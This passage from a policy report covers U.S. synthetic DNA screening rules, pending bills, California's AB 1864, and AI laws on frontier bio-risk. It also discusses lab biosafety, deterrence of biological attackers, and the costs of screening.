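Outside testing is the biggest improvement. NIST will write the standards and test both suppliers and screening services, so a company can no longer qualify just by saying it screens. The penalties are also serious. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and NTI notes that one person's violation can count against a whole institution.

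The policy's legal force comes from federal money, so it does not bind private buyers. A later administration could also revise it without going to Congress. The most immediate limit is that NIST's duties depend on available funding. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but said that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the money (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relaying reporting by Science). If NIST falls behind, suppliers will have no verified service to send their orders to.

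### The bills and California's law

The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), a U.S. Senate bill, would apply to anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make them, to people in the United States, regardless of who funds the customer. Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced it on 29 January. The Commerce Department would have one year to write rules requiring sellers to screen orders against an official list and verify their customers. It would review the rules at least every two years.

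Auditors would check compliance partly by placing simulated suspicious orders at random times. A company that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem, after which courts could impose damages of up to $500,000 on an individual and $750,000 on an organisation. To limit the burden, the bill would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks and let sellers offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record.

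The bill as introduced has no explicit rule on how long sellers must keep records, although the signatories of June's open letter had asked for one. Its audits would presumably require sellers to keep some records, but they may not be kept long enough for an investigation five years later. Congress could easily fix this by adopting the eight-year retention period in the federal policy.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), or H.R. 3029, is much narrower. It would have NIST study how to make screening more accurate and bring companies, universities and customers together to agree on good practice. It authorises $5 million a year from 2027 to 2031, taken from money already authorised for NIST's laboratories. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*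 stresses that the standards would be voluntary and create no new mandates. The bill would not require any seller to screen, though it would make a mandate work better if Congress passed one.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AB 1864 on 30 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), the law requires companies that make or sell synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis machines in the state to follow the 2024 federal framework and publicly declare that they do. Where the framework says a company "should" do something, California treats it as a requirement. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for each day of a violation.

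The White House replaced the 2024 framework five weeks after California adopted it as its standard. AB 1864 refers only to the September 2024 version, and later federal revisions do not apply unless the legislature amends the law. This protects California's rules if the federal government weakens its own, but the state will not automatically benefit from NIST's testing. A company can probably satisfy both governments by following the stricter rule on each point.

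| Measure | Who has duties | Main requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal screening policy | Federally funded researchers and their suppliers | Buy from suppliers that use verified screening | Issued 5 November, full effect in October 2027 |
| S. 3741 | Sellers to anyone in the United States | Screen orders and customers, and pass audits | Introduced in January, not passed |
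| H.R. 3029 | NIST | Develop voluntary standards | Passed by the House in July, with the Senate |
| AB 1864 | Makers and sellers operating in California | Follow the 2024 federal framework | Signed 30 September |

H.R. 3029 went to the Senate on 21 July, according to BillTrack50. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. NTI therefore wants sponsors to merge S. 3741 with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress. Bipartisan sponsors and support from large DNA companies should help, though both were already in place in 2026.

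### What AI laws require of developers

The European Union, California and New York have put duties on AI developers as well. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose AI to the most capable models, which are classed as posing "systemic risk". Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Developers who sign a voluntary code of practice from 2025 must always assess four risks, one of which is that a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

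California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life.

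New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It has similar requirements for published safety plans but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

These laws mostly regulate how developers manage risk. None sets a level of biological ability above which a developer may not release a model, so much still depends on thresholds that the companies choose. The EU has the strongest powers, because the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. California's law makes it harder for a company to quietly abandon its published safeguards, though the company can change them if it explains why.

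The laws can also apply to developers of open-weight models, where testing before release is especially valuable because nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy.

### Accidents in the laboratory

Laboratory safety, or biosafety, protects workers and the public from accidents, which checks on people's motives cannot prevent. AI could increase the number of accidents even if it makes no individual laboratory more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 experienced laboratories each have a 0.1% chance of a serious accident in a year, so one accident is expected annually. If AI helps 500 less experienced groups start similar work, each with a 0.4% chance, they add two expected accidents a year, so a 50% increase in laboratories triples the expected number of accidents.

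This is the practical case for regulating all laboratories by the risk of their work. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends safety rules that become stricter as the work becomes riskier, including for cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments for remote customers. It also recommends a single legal framework for high-risk research and funding to implement it.

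The federal government has so far acted mainly through its own grants. In July 2026, the White House released a policy that ends funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways. It also expands independent review of other risky studies. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) explains that the policy applies if researchers plan to make an agent they designed on a computer, but generally does not prohibit the design work alone. A group of federal agencies will monitor what AI makes possible in biology.

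It is reasonable to treat design and physical work differently, because a computer model cannot infect anyone and many design methods are also useful for developing medicines. But a file is easier to copy than an organism, and someone else could make what the original researchers only designed. Oversight that begins when a team proposes physical work can prevent that team's accidents, but it does little about a design that has already spread.

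Scientists also complained about the wording. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Vague rules are a safety problem because cautious laboratories may stop useful work on outbreaks, while others may decide that the rules do not apply to them.

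### Lone attackers and states

Most of the controls described so far work best against someone who has to buy what they need. A lone attacker may have no laboratory, supplier or colleagues, so a refused order could end the project. A state can make its own DNA, build laboratories and train staff, so screening may slow its programme or leave useful records but is unlikely to stop it.

States do have more to lose, which makes them easier to deter. An attacker who weighs costs and benefits will go ahead only if

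*p* × *B* > *c* + *a* × *R*

where *p* is the chance that the attack works, *B* is what the attacker gains if it does, *c* is the cost of preparing it, *a* is the chance that others identify who was responsible and *R* is the cost of retaliation. Suppose a state puts these at 50%, 100, 20, 30% and 80. The left side is 50 and the right side is 44, so the attack looks worthwhile. If better vaccines and hospitals reduce the expected gain from 100 to 80, the left side falls to 40 and the attack no longer makes sense. Raising the chance of identification from 30% to 50% would also be enough, because the right side would rise to 60.

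The same measures would do much less to deter an individual who wants to kill as many people as possible and expects to die. That person does not fear retaliation and may consider even a well-contained outbreak a success. Governments can still lower *p* and raise *c* by making materials harder to get. Faster vaccines would save lives whether or not they deterred anyone.

This is roughly the logic of *Deterrence by Resilience*, whose lead author, Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, was President Biden's homeland security adviser. The report argues that threats of punishment and attempts to block access are increasingly inadequate as biological capabilities spread. It recommends that the United States make attackers less confident that an attack would succeed, spread widely or give them a strategic advantage.

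The summary lists 22 principal recommendations. Some concern AI directly, such as mandatory biological testing before a model's release and monitoring for misuse afterwards. Others would help with any serious outbreak:

- nationwide monitoring of wastewater and genetic samples to catch unfamiliar diseases early
- forensic tools to determine whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, and where it came from
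- a reserve of private laboratories, computing power and factories that the government could call on in an emergency
- standing arrangements for hospitals to begin clinical trials quickly

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also propose that the United States hold talks with China on reducing biological risks, similar to earlier talks on nuclear terrorism. Such talks matter because neither country's rules bind the other's laboratories, and a pandemic that began in one country could spread to the other.

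The report partly acknowledges a weakness in deterrence by resilience when it describes biology as favouring the attacker. Diseases spread by themselves, while defenders have to reach millions of people. Modest improvements in resilience may therefore save many lives but do little to deter an attacker. A government also has to identify an attacker convincingly before it can retaliate, and a mistaken accusation could start a war. Resilience is still a sensible investment because most of its benefits do not depend on deterrence.

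### Agreeing when to act

Raj Panjabi wants governments to agree in advance on triggers for action. These triggers would limit officials' discretion as well as companies', and officials would not have to spend the first weeks arguing about whether the situation is an emergency.

A useful trigger needs a measurement, an alarm threshold, someone with the authority to act and a prepared response. The Belfer report proposes an early-warning fund that would release emergency money automatically. This is one of the easier kinds of trigger because public health agencies have experience deciding when unusual disease data justify more spending, and an occasional false alarm is affordable.

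A trigger for AI models would be much harder to choose, because benchmark scores and trials with people both have weaknesses. Governments could set a lower trigger for reversible steps, such as limiting a model to vetted users for 60 days, and require stronger evidence before banning it.

### Costs and competition

Sellers worry that screening will cost too much. A study that IFP cites found that checking a customer by hand costs about $14.04, while an AI-assisted check costs $1.18 and is at least as accurate. A typical order for a gene-length sequence costs $70 to $210. Repeating the manual check for every order would add 7% to 20% to the price, while repeating the AI-assisted check would add less than 2%. Checking regular customers would cost less because a seller can reuse much of the first check.

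The burden on small firms is greater than these averages suggest. A large seller can spread the cost of software, staff and audits over many orders. NTI has pointed out that the fixed costs of screening weigh more heavily on sellers as DNA gets cheaper. Free screening tools exist, so the main expense is investigating customers whose orders raise questions. A credential that researchers could obtain once and show to several sellers would reduce the repeated work.

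Researchers also face delays. A university scientist with an established record may get the faster review that S. 3741 allows, while someone at a new company or an independent laboratory may have to answer more questions. Universities will probably centralise purchasing to protect their federal funding, since one researcher's mistake could affect everyone. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expects the new federal policy to create a lot of work for biosafety officers at research institutions.

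For society as a whole, screening looks like good value. According to British studies cited by IFP, every £1 spent on screening in the United Kingdom brings £3.50 in benefits, for a net gain of £150 million a year. These figures imply annual costs of about £60 million and benefits of about £210 million. But the benefits come from preventing pandemics, and nobody knows how likely those pandemics would be without screening. The net gain would disappear if the studies overestimated the harm prevented by a factor of 3.5, and it would be larger if they underestimated how much AI will raise the risk.

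Companies also fear that buyers will switch to foreign sellers to avoid the rules. S. 3741 limits this by covering foreign companies that sell to Americans, so they could not undercut American sellers by skipping the checks. It offers less protection in other markets, where an American company might compete with rivals that don't have to pay for checks. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules, which would narrow this cost difference.

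Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to the American market may spread screening further than diplomacy would. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had already adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to remain eligible for US grants. This is only one case, but the same motive should apply to any company with many American-funded customers. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. For example, established sellers might support expensive requirements that they already meet but new competitors cannot afford.

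### The slow work of public health

Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told Science that screening is necessary but only one of many tools. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines, hospital preparedness and other measures that would help in any pandemic. Screening appeals to politicians partly because companies and their customers pay most of its cost, while hospitals and disease monitoring need public money every year, even when there is no major outbreak.

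IFP agrees that defences such as vaccines and protective equipment are the long-term answer, and sees screening as a way to delay an attack until those defences are ready. Even the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, which it calls the fastest in history, left poorer countries waiting more than two years for adequate coverage. If screening delays an attack by five years but governments build no defences in that time, people will be just as vulnerable afterwards.
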